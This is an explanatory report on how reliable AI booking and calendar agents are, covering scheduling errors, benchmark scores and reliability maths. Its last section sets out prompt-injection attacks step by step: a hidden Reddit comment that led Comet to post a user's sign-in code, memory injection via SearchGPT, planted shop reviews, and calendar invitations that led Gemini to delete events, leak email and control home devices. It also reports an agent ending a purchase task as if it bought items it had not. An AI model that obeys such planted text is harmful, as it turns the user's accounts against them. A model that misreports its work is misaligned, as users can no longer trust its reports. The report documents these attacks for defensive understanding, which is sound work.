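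The agent can avoid the calculation by entering 15:00 with London as the time zone and leaving the conversion to the calendar. It should name the city, because abbreviations can also cause errors. *TCP* (2025), a benchmark for planning under time constraints, describes a model that took Central European Time (CET) to be two hours ahead of UTC, which is the summer offset, instead of one. The model therefore gave a project's finishing time as 13:00 GMT instead of 14:00.

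In another case from the same benchmark, the model correctly converted 8 am in eastern Australia to 22:00 GMT on the previous day, but then scheduled a task for that time even though the project couldn't start until midnight. A calendar that converts time zones automatically would not prevent this mistake, because the model's conversion was already correct.

*Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) examined 200 wrong answers that the model Llama3-70B gave to questions combining times and places. In 48.2 per cent of them, the model used the wrong UTC offset for at least one location. It mishandled daylight-saving time in 25.3 per cent, and in 22.3 per cent it had both offsets right but miscalculated the difference. These shares don't show how often the model failed, and Llama3-70B dates from 2024. But they suggest that giving an agent both UTC offsets would prevent only some of the mistakes.

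A newer benchmark, *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), tests models on 10,000 generated questions and 500 more natural ones that people checked. It covers hours that are skipped or repeated when clocks change, time zones with half-hour offsets, and journeys across the international date line. Its main measure gives no credit for nearly correct answers, which suits calendar work because a call entered an hour early is still wrong.

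### Recurring events, duplicates and the wrong calendar

A request such as "move my Thursday meeting to 4 pm" is ambiguous if the meeting happens every week. The agent may move every future meeting when the user meant only the next one, and all the guests may be notified. The user can avoid this by saying "only on 15 October" or "every week from 15 October", and by checking which option the agent has chosen before approving the change.

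A mistake in how an event repeats can stay hidden for months. Suppose a book club meets on the second Tuesday of each month, starting on 13 October 2026, and the agent sets the event to repeat every four weeks. The next two dates, 10 November and 8 December, are correct. The January event then falls on the 5th, a week before the club meets on the 12th. Someone who checks only the next two events will miss the error, but it is visible in the repeat rule.

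An agent that loses track of what it has done can create duplicate events. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work through direct links to business software, lists repeating a completed action as a category of error. In a calendar, this might happen when the agent sends an event, receives no reply in time and sends it again.

An agent may also create a duplicate because it failed to find the original. In WebArena-Pro, a Claude agent that had to publish an existing page called "my summer vacation" concluded that the page didn't exist and stopped, although other agents found it. A calendar agent that made the same mistake with a dinner might add it a second time. Google Calendar can add restaurant reservations automatically from Gmail, so the dinner may already be on the calendar. The agent should therefore search the whole day for similar events before creating one.

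Gemini puts new events on the user's default calendar unless the user names another. If colleagues share that calendar, one of them may read an entry for a private dinner before the user deletes it.

### How agents score on scheduling tasks

The clearest recent figures on how well agents operate a calendar website come from *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which tested six agents on ten kinds of site. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed on the calendar and email sites, and its simple average across all ten kinds of site.

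| Agent | Calendar | Email | Average of ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's computer-use agent | 79.4 | 91.7 | 85.3 |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 73.3 | 89.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 52.2 | 60.6 | 58.2 |
| UI-TARS | 18.9 | 71.1 | 37.1 |
| Fara | 16.1 | 50.0 | 35.7 |
| GUI-Owl | 10.6 | 58.3 | 34.4 |

Every agent did worse on the calendar than its average across all tasks, so OpenAI's warning from January 2025 still partly applied in June 2026. The gap was largest for UI-TARS, Fara and GUI-Owl, three open-weight models built to operate screens. UI-TARS completed most of the email tasks but fewer than one in five of the calendar tasks. Good results on email therefore don't show that such a model can manage a calendar page, which matters to anyone who runs one at home for privacy.

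The six-point gap between the Claude and OpenAI agents is less informative. The percentages are consistent with 180 attempts per site, which would mean the agents differed by only 11 successes.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* also scores exploration, broadly the part of a task where the agent finds what it needs on the site, separately from execution. On the calendar site, Claude's exploration succeeded in 79.4 per cent of cases, the same as its overall success rate there. On the shopping site, its exploration succeeded in 98.9 per cent of cases, but it completed only 82.8 per cent. Claude's calendar failures therefore seem to have come from failing to find the right event or page. If so, a user can help by giving the event's exact title and date.

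These figures don't apply to connectors, which bypass the web page, and they cover tasks with a definite right answer. Much of a human assistant's calendar work involves judgement, such as deciding which of two clashing meetings to move. *PEARL* (2026) introduced a benchmark for this, CalConflictBench, which gives an agent a series of clashes and feedback after each decision, so that it can learn what the user cares about. The paper found that agents were weak at working out the user's preferences, remembering them and refining them over a long series of decisions.

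A user can reduce that weakness by writing rules instead of waiting for the agent to learn them. Rules such as "Never move a medical appointment" and "ask before moving anything with guests from outside the company" are clear enough for the agent to follow the first time. The agent will still run into conflicts that no rule covers, and it should leave those to the user.

Scheduling between several people also raises privacy questions. *CalBench* (2026) had seven models arrange meetings while each agent could see only its own user's calendar. The agents exchanged messages and then entered their decisions separately. The benchmark could measure how far the agents fell short of the best schedules because a conventional solver had already calculated them.

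An agent negotiating a meeting time can make agreement easier by revealing more, for example that the user can't meet at 3 pm because of a hospital appointment. "Not free at 3" would usually be enough. The user should tell the agent to share only free times, because a private detail can't be taken back once a colleague has read it.

### Checking a finished event

The user should open the event in the calendar itself and check five details:

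- **Date:** the weekday and date match the original request or booking, and any repeat rule is right.
- **Time zone:** the event shows the intended local time in the right city, especially in late October and March.
- **Duration:** the event covers the whole commitment, including travel if the user asked for it.
- **Guests:** the list contains the right people at the right addresses, or nobody if the event is private.
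- **Calendar:** the event is in the right account, appears only once, and is visible only to the people who should see it.

For an event with guests, the user should make these checks before the agent sends the invitation.

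## Measuring whether an agent can be relied on

To measure how often an agent succeeds at tasks such as booking a restaurant, researchers give it hundreds of them and have people or software mark the results. On the best-known test, the top score rose from about 15 per cent in October 2024 to about 85 per cent in 2026. On a harder successor with much longer tasks, the best agents still complete fewer than half. A restaurant booking takes a person longer than a typical task in the first test but far less time than one in the second, so neither score is a good estimate of how often a booking will succeed.

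### How a test decides that a task succeeded

OSWorld, the older of these two tests, scores an agent by the state of the computer after the agent has stopped, regardless of whether the agent claims to have finished. It has 369 tasks, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that each task comes with a written instruction, a saved virtual machine with the right files and programs already open, and a script that inspects the machine at the end. For a task like adding a dinner to a calendar program, the script could look for an event with the right date and time in the program's saved data.

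Such a script checks only what its author thought to check. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper that introduced the harder successor, uses the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the script checks only the places along the way, a driving route passes. A script can also miss damage the agent does along the way. An agent that adds the dinner but deletes a dental appointment would pass a check that looks only for the dinner. In one of the paper's own examples, an agent uploads a software project as asked but leaks a secret access key in one of its files.

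WebArena applies the same idea to websites. Its researchers run copies of shops, forums and other sites, using open-source software and data imported from real ones. *WebArena* (2023) explains that live sites change their content and may show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, so researchers couldn't use them to compare agents fairly over time. Because the copies avoid CAPTCHAs, a good WebArena score doesn't predict whether a real site will let the agent in. Getting in was the main obstacle for Kawale's agent on the Indian railway site.

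Fixed rules can also reject correct work. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a comparison of human and rule-based judgements on a sample of WebArena runs by an agent using Claude 3.7. People judged 55.1 per cent of the runs successful, but only 30.8 per cent passed under the rules.

WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, including Amazon and Google Maps, according to *WAREX* (2025). The researchers can't inspect Amazon's database, so a language model judges each run from the screenshots and the agent's final answer. The judge may accept an answer that the agent invented. Xue and colleagues found that this happened often, so the judge passed many failed runs.

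Researchers built a test called Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. At least two people marked every run, and a third settled disagreements. The team also developed an automatic judge, WebJudge. It lists the task's requirements, such as a restaurant's location and rating, selects the relevant screenshots, and judges the run from those screenshots and the record of the agent's actions. It does not use the agent's final answer. Running on OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with the human verdict 85.7 per cent of the time.

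### From 15 to 85 per cent on OSWorld

| Model | Date of result | OSWorld score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 14.9 |
| UI-TARS | January 2025 | 24.6 |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | January 2025 | 38.1 |
| UI-TARS-2 | September 2025 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 83.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2026 | 85.0 |
| People | | 72.4 |

The first Claude score was about twice the 7.7 per cent Anthropic reported for the next-best model of its kind. The three 2026 scores, which R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' own documents, come from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test. Small differences between rows mean little, because developers choose how many steps to allow, and OpenAI found that its agent scored higher with more steps.

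A score above 72.4 per cent doesn't mean an agent is more dependable than a person. The median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, and few tasks involve more than one or two programs. The test also measures unsupervised work. In a sample OSWorld prompt that OpenAI published, the user tells the agent, "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." A user who reads each confirmation request carefully could therefore prevent some of the errors that lower an agent's score.

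OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent scored 87 per cent on WebVoyager but only 58.1 per cent on WebArena, where people scored 78.2 per cent. OpenAI attributed the gap to WebArena's more complex tasks, since most WebVoyager tasks are relatively simple. The marking may also have widened the gap, because WebArena's rules reject some correct runs and WebVoyager's usual judge accepts some failed ones. According to the news aggregator gentic.news, the best WebVoyager score had reached 97.1 per cent by mid-2026, so the test can hardly distinguish between good agents.

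### The case that early scores were inflated

Xue and colleagues argued in April 2025 that results like the 87 per cent had made people too optimistic about web agents. To show how easy WebVoyager was, they built an agent that could only write a Google query, open one of the results and look for the answer there. It solved 51 per cent of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks without using a site's menus or forms. On a sample from Online-Mind2Web, it solved 22 per cent of the tasks overall and about 3 per cent of the hardest ones.

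Of six full agents tested on Online-Mind2Web, Operator completed 61.3 per cent of the tasks, Claude 3.7 completed 56.3 per cent, and the other four completed between 28 and 31 per cent. The best of these four, by a slight margin, was SeeAct, an agent from early 2024. The three newer agents it beat included Browser Use, whose developers had claimed a score close to 90 per cent on WebVoyager.

This is strong evidence that WebVoyager was a poor measure of how well an agent can operate a site. It is weaker evidence about how useful agents were, because agents in the study were instructed not to use Google, and a user who wants a restaurant's opening hours doesn't care whether the agent finds them by searching. But an agent can't reserve a table just by searching. The study also left out sites with strong protection against bots, which made its tasks easier than some real bookings.

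OpenAI had already conceded that most WebVoyager tasks were simple. Later evidence on the wider argument is mixed. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* gave UI-TARS-2's score on Online-Mind2Web as 88.2 per cent in September 2025. A month later, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported a best score of 42.3 per cent on the same test, from 22 runs using 12 models and two harnesses made for web tasks.

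Differences in marking may explain part of this gap. When Xue and colleagues had different versions of WebJudge mark the same Operator runs, Operator's score ranged from 58.3 to 71.8 per cent. That 13.5-point spread is much smaller than the 46 points between UI-TARS-2 and the leaderboard's best run, so the agents probably differed too. ByteDance had trained UI-TARS-2 specifically to operate interfaces, whereas the leaderboard's agents were general models connected to ready-made harnesses.

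The harness also affects the cost. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* runs, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0 per cent with one harness, for $1,577 (about $5.26 a task), and 36.7 per cent with the other, for $246 (about 82 cents a task). A buyer can therefore learn little from a model's score about a product that connects the same model to different software.

In the Online-Mind2Web study, Xue and colleagues classed 57.7 per cent of Operator's errors as wrong or missing filters and sorting, and 19.6 per cent as navigation errors. Operator often ignored limits on numbers and times or entered the wrong range. These mistakes matter for bookings because the date and party size on a restaurant site are settings of this kind.

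### Copies of booking and calendar sites

Bookings are awkward to test on live sites because an agent that completes one takes a real table or charges a real card. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using working copies of 11 well-known sites, including OpenTable, Google Calendar, Airbnb and United Airlines. The prices, dates and availability never change, the agent is already signed in, and there are no CAPTCHAs. Researchers can also make a site slow or have it return errors to see how an agent responds.

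REAL has 112 tasks. In one, the user wants to return to the last place they stayed in London with a rating of at least 4.5 stars. The agent has to find it, book it for 12 to 14 December, and send the landlord a message that mentions the earlier stay. When a task involves changing something, software compares the site's stored data before and after the agent's work, and the agent passes only if every required detail matches exactly. For questions, a language model marks the written answer against a list of criteria. Some tasks require the agent to pass both checks. A few tasks are impossible, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist, and the agent has to report that it couldn't complete them.

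| Agent | Tasks completed (%) | Number out of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| People, with three minutes per task | 96.42 | 108 |
| Anthropic's computer-use agent | 42.90 | 48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in REAL's own harness | 41.07 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in REAL's own harness | 38.39 | 43 |
| OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent | 7.14 | 8 |

The copy of United's site was one of the two hardest for the models. The score of 7.14 per cent for OpenAI's agent is surprisingly low, because Operator, which used the same model, completed 61.3 per cent of the Online-Mind2Web tasks. The way the researchers connected the agent to the test may have lowered its score, so this result is weak evidence about Operator's ability to make bookings.

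These scores come from 2025 models and are too old to describe the agents on sale now. But they show that agents could fail most booking and scheduling tasks that people finished within three minutes, even when no site blocked the agents.

The marking in REAL isn't fully reliable either. *WAREX* used a language model to mark all 112 tasks because it found this more accurate than the comparison of stored data. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) adds that the tasks were never automatically checked for feasibility and that each exists in only one version. An agent that passes with one set of free tables might fail with another. *StressWeb* (2026) tests how well agents cope with such variation on ten generated sites, including a restaurant reservation system and a calendar.

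AGI Inc, the company behind REAL, argues that an agent that can do a task on a copy of a site should be able to do it on the real one. This is reasonable for reading pages and filling in forms. But real sites also have logins, changing availability and bot filters, so a score on the copies is probably closer to an upper limit.

### OSWorld 2.0 and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 appeared in June 2026, when the best agents were already scoring around 80 per cent on the original. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a written guide, matching receipts in an email account to charges at a bank, and finding the employee's details in an old report. While it is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is simulated by another AI model.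 Steel.dev quotes another task, in which the agent has to select a Deluxe Suite at the Paris hotel Le Meurice on a travel site and stop before the page that asks for personal information.

A script checks each finished task against an average of 27 conditions. Researchers turn the results into two different scores, which *RSIAgent* (2026) writes as

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

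N is the number of tasks, and s is the share of available credit the agent earned on a task, from 0 to 1. The binary score, also called the strict score, counts only tasks with full credit.

Partial and strict scores can rank the same two agents in opposite orders. Suppose each agent handles ten dinner requests, and each request has four equally weighted conditions: the right restaurant, date, party size and calendar entry. The first agent gets the date wrong every time and everything else right, so its partial score is 75 and its strict score is 0. The second completes seven requests perfectly and meets none of the conditions on the other three, so it scores 70 on both measures.

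At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best strict score, 20.6 per cent, and a partial score of 54.8 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, a gain of about 18 points over Opus 4.8's partial score. Neither partial score can be compared with the 20.6 per cent, because only the strict score is the share of tasks completed.

Even that comparison is rough, because OpenAI used the August 2026 version of the test, which changed some tasks and their marking, and ran only the 82 tasks that work offline. The table shows other results, mostly from Steel.dev's leaderboard as of late November 2026.

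| Model | Who ran the test | Partial (%) | Strict (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The test's authors | 49.5 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The test's authors | 54.8 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7 | 27.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 69.2 | None listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6 | None listed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and marking | 77.9 | 41.7 |

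Snorkel AI, a data company, helped create the test but doesn't make any of these models, so its two rows are the most independent of the later results. The set-up can make a large difference to a model's score. Snorkel measured Claude Opus 5 at 68.3 per cent partial and 31.4 per cent strict, but the same model has 75.4 and 39.6 per cent in a table that Vellum, an AI software company, reproduced from Anthropic. That difference is larger than the gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra, so we can't tell from the table which of those two is better.

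Agents do worse on longer tasks. At launch, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed between 20 and 24 per cent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No agent in that comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to agents losing track of instructions, missing messages, skipping checks, or guessing when they should have asked the user. Few failures came from errors in clicking or typing.

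These runs were also expensive and slow. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 a task at its most thorough setting. OpenAI estimated that Astra would take roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why small errors add up

Suppose a booking takes 30 steps, the agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the booking. If mistakes occur independently, the chance of success is 0.98 multiplied by itself 30 times:

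0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

An agent that almost never makes a visible mistake can still fail many tasks. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of completing a 30-step task is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance, it would have to get each step right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

The same calculation roughly accounts for the drop in scores between the two versions of OSWorld. The leading agents scored 79 to 83 per cent on the original, where a task takes about 30 steps, which implies a success rate of 99.2 to 99.4 per cent per step. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.7 took an average of 318 steps per task when it made one action at a time. At the same per-step rates, an agent would complete 8 to 14 per cent of tasks of that length, and Opus 4.7 scored 13.9 per cent.

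The close match may be partly luck. The agents also failed at least three quarters of the shortest OSWorld 2.0 tasks, so length isn't the only difficulty. Mistakes aren't independent either, because an agent that misreads the date once will probably repeat the error on every later page.

The calculation also assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake, such as a wrong date. If e is the chance of an error at each step and c is the share of errors that the agent notices and repairs in time, the chance of completing n steps is

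(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

For a 30-step task, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired | 98% of steps right at first (e = 0.02) | 99% of steps right at first (e = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 74% |
| Half | 74% | 86% |
| 80% | 89% | 94% |
| 90% | 94% | 97% |

Repairing half its errors helps an agent as much as making half as many. On longer tasks, it has to repair a far larger share of them. An agent that makes errors on 2 per cent of steps and repairs 90 per cent of them has only a 55 per cent chance of completing a 300-step task.

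Xue and colleagues found that Operator routinely checked its work by rereading the task's requirements and correcting missing filters, which they considered one reason for its high score. But on the tasks it completed, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and hard tasks could take up to 44 minutes. Extra steps don't always come from careful checking. Operator, Claude 3.7 and Browser Use all took nearly twice as many steps on failed tasks as on successful ones, mainly because they repeated actions or ran into pop-ups. Seeing an agent click the same button several times is a good reason for a user to step in.

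Other agents carry on without checking their work. Garg and colleagues describe one that had to buy two items on the copy of Amazon. It clicked the wrong button for the second item, checked out with only one in the cart, and ended the task as if it had bought both. The agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on recovering from and repairing errors. Newer models may be better at this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it has completed a task.

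Errors also have to be corrected before the agent takes an action that is hard to undo. Correcting a wrong date takes a few seconds before the agent presses "Reserve", but may cost a deposit afterwards.

### One success and success every time

An agent that can do a task may still not do it reliably. In OpenAI's trials, the Computer-Using Agent found a suitable concert hall in 8 out of 10 attempts with the more detailed prompt. If its true success rate is 80 per cent and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is

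1 − 0.2³ = 99.2 per cent

The chance of three successes in three attempts is

0.8³ = 51.2 per cent

The difference is more extreme for the townhouse search, where the agent succeeded in 3 out of 10 attempts. In five attempts, it would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once and a 0.2 per cent chance of succeeding every time.

The first kind of figure suits a task where the user can compare several results and keep the best, such as a flight search. A user who wants an agent to add every work meeting to a calendar needs the second kind.

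An average score doesn't show how often an agent will succeed on a particular task. An agent that scores 80 per cent on a test might succeed four times out of five on every task, or always succeed on 80 per cent of the tasks and never on the rest. In the first case, trying again usually works. In the second, an agent that fails on one restaurant's booking page will fail there every time, but it can be relied on for pages where it has succeeded before. Distinguishing the two cases requires running the same task repeatedly.

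Developers also differ in how they turn several runs into one published score. According to Steel.dev, Google's 69.2 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 is the best of three complete runs, and Anthropic's first published result for Claude Opus 5, 70.6 per cent, is an average of five. OpenAI's 72.6 per cent is Astra's highest score across settings for how long the model reasons. An average is a better guide than a best score to what a user will get on the first attempt.

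A short record is weak evidence of reliability, even if it is perfect. The Computer-Using Agent created a shopping list in 10 out of 10 attempts, but an agent with a true success rate of 74 per cent would get the same result about one time in 20. To rule out a rate below 99 per cent with the same confidence, a tester would need 299 successes in a row. Few users will run that many trials, so a handful of good bookings isn't enough reason for them to stop checking.

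Retrying is also riskier for a booking than for a search, because the first attempt may have gone through even though the agent reported an error.

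## Why acting on websites exposes the user to new attacks

The tests in the previous section used pages that nobody had written to mislead agents. On the open web, anyone who can post a review or send an email can put text in front of an agent, which may mistake it for an instruction from its user. A chat assistant that makes this mistake usually gives the user a bad answer, but a web agent can carry out the instruction in the user's accounts.

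### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

A web agent has to read text written by other people to book a table. For the dinner request, the user may write only one sentence, but the agent reads restaurant descriptions, menus, reviews and cancellation terms, and perhaps a confirmation email and a week of calendar entries.

The model receives the user's request together with text that strangers wrote on the web page. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on shopping agents, explains that the model cannot reliably treat the request as an instruction and the page text as only information. An instruction in a review can therefore influence the agent's next click, as the user's request does. An attacker who alters one page can influence many steps, because the page or the agent's notes about it stay in the model's input.

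Ordinary software avoids this problem by keeping commands and data apart. If a guest types an order to cancel every reservation into the name box of a well-built booking site, the site stores the text as a name. A language model has no separate place for data. Developers can label page content as untrusted, but the label is also input, and the model may not always follow it. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, recommends keeping the user's instructions and the page's contents clearly apart, but still advises browser makers to treat whatever the model then proposes as potentially unsafe.

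Wang, Li and colleagues point out that a plainly written instruction in a product review or a page comment can be enough for an attack, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. People may not be able to see the instruction. An agent that works from page text can pick up white letters on a white background, or a note in the page's code, while the user sees an ordinary page.

An agent that works only from screenshots never receives the page's code, but hidden instructions can still reach it, so switching from page text to screenshots doesn't protect the user. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib describe instructions in an image that a model can pick up but a person can't see. They call prompt injection a systemic problem for AI browsers.

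### How the text gains the user's authority

The more a system can do, the more harm a false instruction can cause. If a stranger's text controls an agent in a logged-in session, the stranger can do anything in the user's account that the agent can.

Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the browser company Brave, demonstrated this in 2025 on Comet, Perplexity's browser. Their demonstration ran as follows:

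1. A user opened a discussion on Reddit and asked Comet to summarise it. One comment contained instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it.
2. Comet read the comment, followed the instructions, and looked up the user's email address on their Perplexity account page.
3. It started a sign-in to Perplexity with that address, which caused Perplexity to email a one-time code. Comet then read the code in Gmail, where the user was already signed in.
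4. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could read them and take over the Perplexity account.

The user did nothing beyond asking for a summary. The one-time code didn't help, because it proves only that whoever is signing in can read the account holder's email, which Comet could do. Many booking sites also email sign-in codes, so an agent with access to the inbox may be able to get into accounts that the user never gave it access to.

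Perplexity acknowledged the report within two days and released a first fix, which Chaikin and Sahib found incomplete the next day. The flaw appeared to be fixed in mid-August, and they published their findings on 20 August. Further testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave was developing a competing agent at the time, so it had an interest in showing Comet's weaknesses, but Perplexity's response supports the main finding.

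Willison (2025) wrote in his October coverage of Brave's second set of findings that the ease of demonstrating such attacks helped explain why he remained "deeply skeptical of the browser agents category as a whole". That ease is good evidence that a product is vulnerable, but much weaker evidence of how often anyone attacks its users.

### The same text read by an assistant and by an agent

Suppose a restaurant review contains an instruction to send the reader's recent emails to an outside address. A chat assistant with no access to the user's email can't comply. At worst, it repeats the instruction or gives a distorted answer, such as recommending the wrong restaurant, and the user can ignore that. A web agent signed in to the user's email could open the inbox, copy the messages and send them, and the user couldn't take them back.

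A chat assistant with web search has part of this exposure. ChatGPT has used a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages, and that model can't see the notes ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations, which OpenAI calls memories. According to *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, by the security company Tenable, an attacker could still plant instructions in ChatGPT's memories by posting text in the comment section of a news site or blog, and then extract the user's other memories. Tenable rated the flaw medium severity.

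An assistant that chooses which web addresses to open can leak data, even if it can't fill in a form. Opening a page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and the address in that request can contain a small amount of data.

Connectors further increase the user's exposure, because an assistant that can read email and change a calendar has both private information and a way to act. Assistants and agents differ in degree, depending on what the system can read, reach and change.

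| System | Strangers' text it reads | Private information within reach | What a false instruction could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant without search or connectors | Only what the user pastes or uploads | The conversation and any memories | A wrong or misleading answer |
| Chat assistant with web search | Web pages, including comments and reviews | The conversation and any memories | A wrong answer, or a leak through the addresses it opens |
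| Chat assistant with email and calendar connectors | Emails, invitations and shared files | The inbox and the calendar | Any change the connectors allow, such as a deleted event |
| Web agent in a cloud browser with one sign-in | Every page it opens | That account, and what the user has told it | Actions in that account and forms sent to other sites |
| Web agent in the user's everyday browser | Every page it opens | Every account where the browser is signed in | Actions in any of those accounts |

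An agent that looks for an available restaurant table without signing in to any account can be tricked into proposing a bad restaurant or passing on the user's phone number, but it can't leak the user's emails because it has no access to them. A chat assistant with full access to email and a calendar may be more dangerous.

OpenAI's discontinued browser, Atlas, had a "logged out mode" in which ChatGPT could act without the user's account credentials, according to Fortune (2025). This mode was better suited to searching for restaurants than to adding an entry to a private calendar.

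Logging out doesn't remove every risk, because a click alone can do harm. Fortune also described a demonstration in which an Atlas user added hidden copy commands to the buttons on a page. An agent that clicked such a button could overwrite the user's clipboard without detecting the change, and the user might later paste something the attacker had chosen.

### Why the same-origin policy doesn't help

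Browsers already stop code from one website reading data that belongs to another, under a rule called the same-origin policy. Without this rule, a restaurant's page could read the email open in the next tab.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, set out how the rule works. The origin of a page w has three parts:

o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w))

A page's origin consists of its scheme (the method of connection, such as https), its host (the name of the site) and its port (a number that identifies a channel on the site's server). When a script on one page requests data from another, the browser allows access only if all three parts match. A restaurant's page and the user's calendar may both use https and the same port, but their hosts differ, so the browser blocks a script on the restaurant's page from reading the calendar.

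The browser's same-origin policy restricts how scripts on one website can read data from another, but it doesn't stop people from copying information between sites. For example, a user can read an appointment in their calendar and type it into a restaurant's form. An agent reads and types much as a person does, so the browser lets it copy information in the same way.

| How calendar data might reach the restaurant's page | What the browser does |
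|---|---|
| A script on the restaurant's page requests it | Compares the origins and refuses |
| The user copies it from the calendar and pastes it | Allows it, because the user chose to do it |
| The agent reads the calendar and types it into the page | Allows it, because the agent has the same access as the user |

In the last case, the agent's record of the task carries the data between the sites. An agent that checked the calendar in step 3 may still have the appointments in its input when it opens a malicious page in step 20. Closing the calendar tab doesn't remove them. UI-TARS, for example, keeps every thought it writes, so a note such as "busy at 6 pm, hospital appointment" stays available for the rest of the task.

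Wang, Chen and colleagues compare the injected text to a script that runs in the agent instead of the browser. Attackers have long been able to get around the same-origin policy by planting code on a trusted site, a technique called cross-site scripting. To steal calendar data that way, they need a flaw in the calendar site. If an agent has read the calendar, they can instead put text on any page it visits afterwards.

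Data can also cross between sites without an attacker. Suppose a hotel's page displays a panel from the user's loyalty scheme, which has a different origin, and the user asks the agent to summarise the page in a note to the hotel. The agent sees one page, so it may include the membership number from the panel even though the user never asked it to pass that on.

The researchers built a benchmark to measure both kinds of leak. It pairs ten categories of page holding private information with five categories that could receive it. They tested six models and five browsers with built-in agents, and found that the agents regularly carried data across origins, with and without an attack. Most of the pages were artificial, which kept real people's data out of the experiment but also means the results don't show how often such leaks happen in daily use.

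A browser can't solve this by forbidding agents to carry anything between sites, because the dinner request requires the agent to copy the time and address from the restaurant's page into the calendar. A workable rule has to distinguish the transfers the user wants from the rest. Researchers have begun to design origin rules for agents.

### What strangers can write in a booking or a calendar

Booking sites consist largely of text from people the user has never met. The restaurant or host writes the listing, past guests write the reviews, and advertisers supply the banners. Some of these people gain from each booking, so they have a reason to influence an agent, and the text they supply gives them a way to do it.

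*Who Pays the Price?* tested attackers who could change only reviews, their ratings and seller-provided information in a copy of an online shop. They had no access to the agent, the browser or the shop's own systems. A rival or a dishonest owner would have similar opportunities on a restaurant site.

The victim may be someone other than the user. If a planted review steers the agent to a particular restaurant, the user may still have a good dinner, while other restaurants lose a customer and the booking site's rankings become less trustworthy. For this reason, Wang, Li and colleagues recorded whether the attacker succeeded separately from whether the agent still did its job. Applied to the dinner request, the two measures give four outcomes:

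| | The agent books the right table | The agent fails to book it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker succeeds | The user sees a correct booking and may never notice the attack | The user loses the booking and suffers the attack as well |
| The attacker fails | The task goes as it should | The planted text disrupts the task without achieving its purpose |

The top left outcome is the hardest for a user to detect. Attacks aimed at users succeeded in roughly half of the runs and mostly left the shopping task intact. The checks recommended earlier, such as comparing the confirmation email with the request, would not reveal such an attack because they only show whether the booking is right. To find out what else the agent did, the user would have to look at sent emails, other orders and account settings.

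Email and calendars let an attacker target a particular person. Anyone who knows that person's email address can send them a message, or an invitation that may go straight into their calendar. Spammers exploited this before web agents existed. Tenable's *No, You Aren’t Being Invited to Win a New Car* explains that they needed only an email address to add events to someone's calendar, and that the calendar was working as intended. A person can dismiss a suspicious event, but an assistant that summarises the week reads it along with everything else.

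In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used calendar invitations, emails and shared documents to attack Google's Gemini assistants. The attacker sent the victim an invitation with instructions in its title. Nothing happened until the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up. Gemini then read the title to answer the question and could follow the instructions.

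The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks. In the mildest, the planted text changed what Gemini told the user in that conversation. Others deleted calendar events or sent out the contents of emails and meetings. An invitation could also make Gemini open the windows or switch on the boiler in a connected home, or start a Zoom call on the user's phone that streamed video of them.

Gemini made the calendar changes through direct links, which deliver the text of an invitation to the model just as a web page would.

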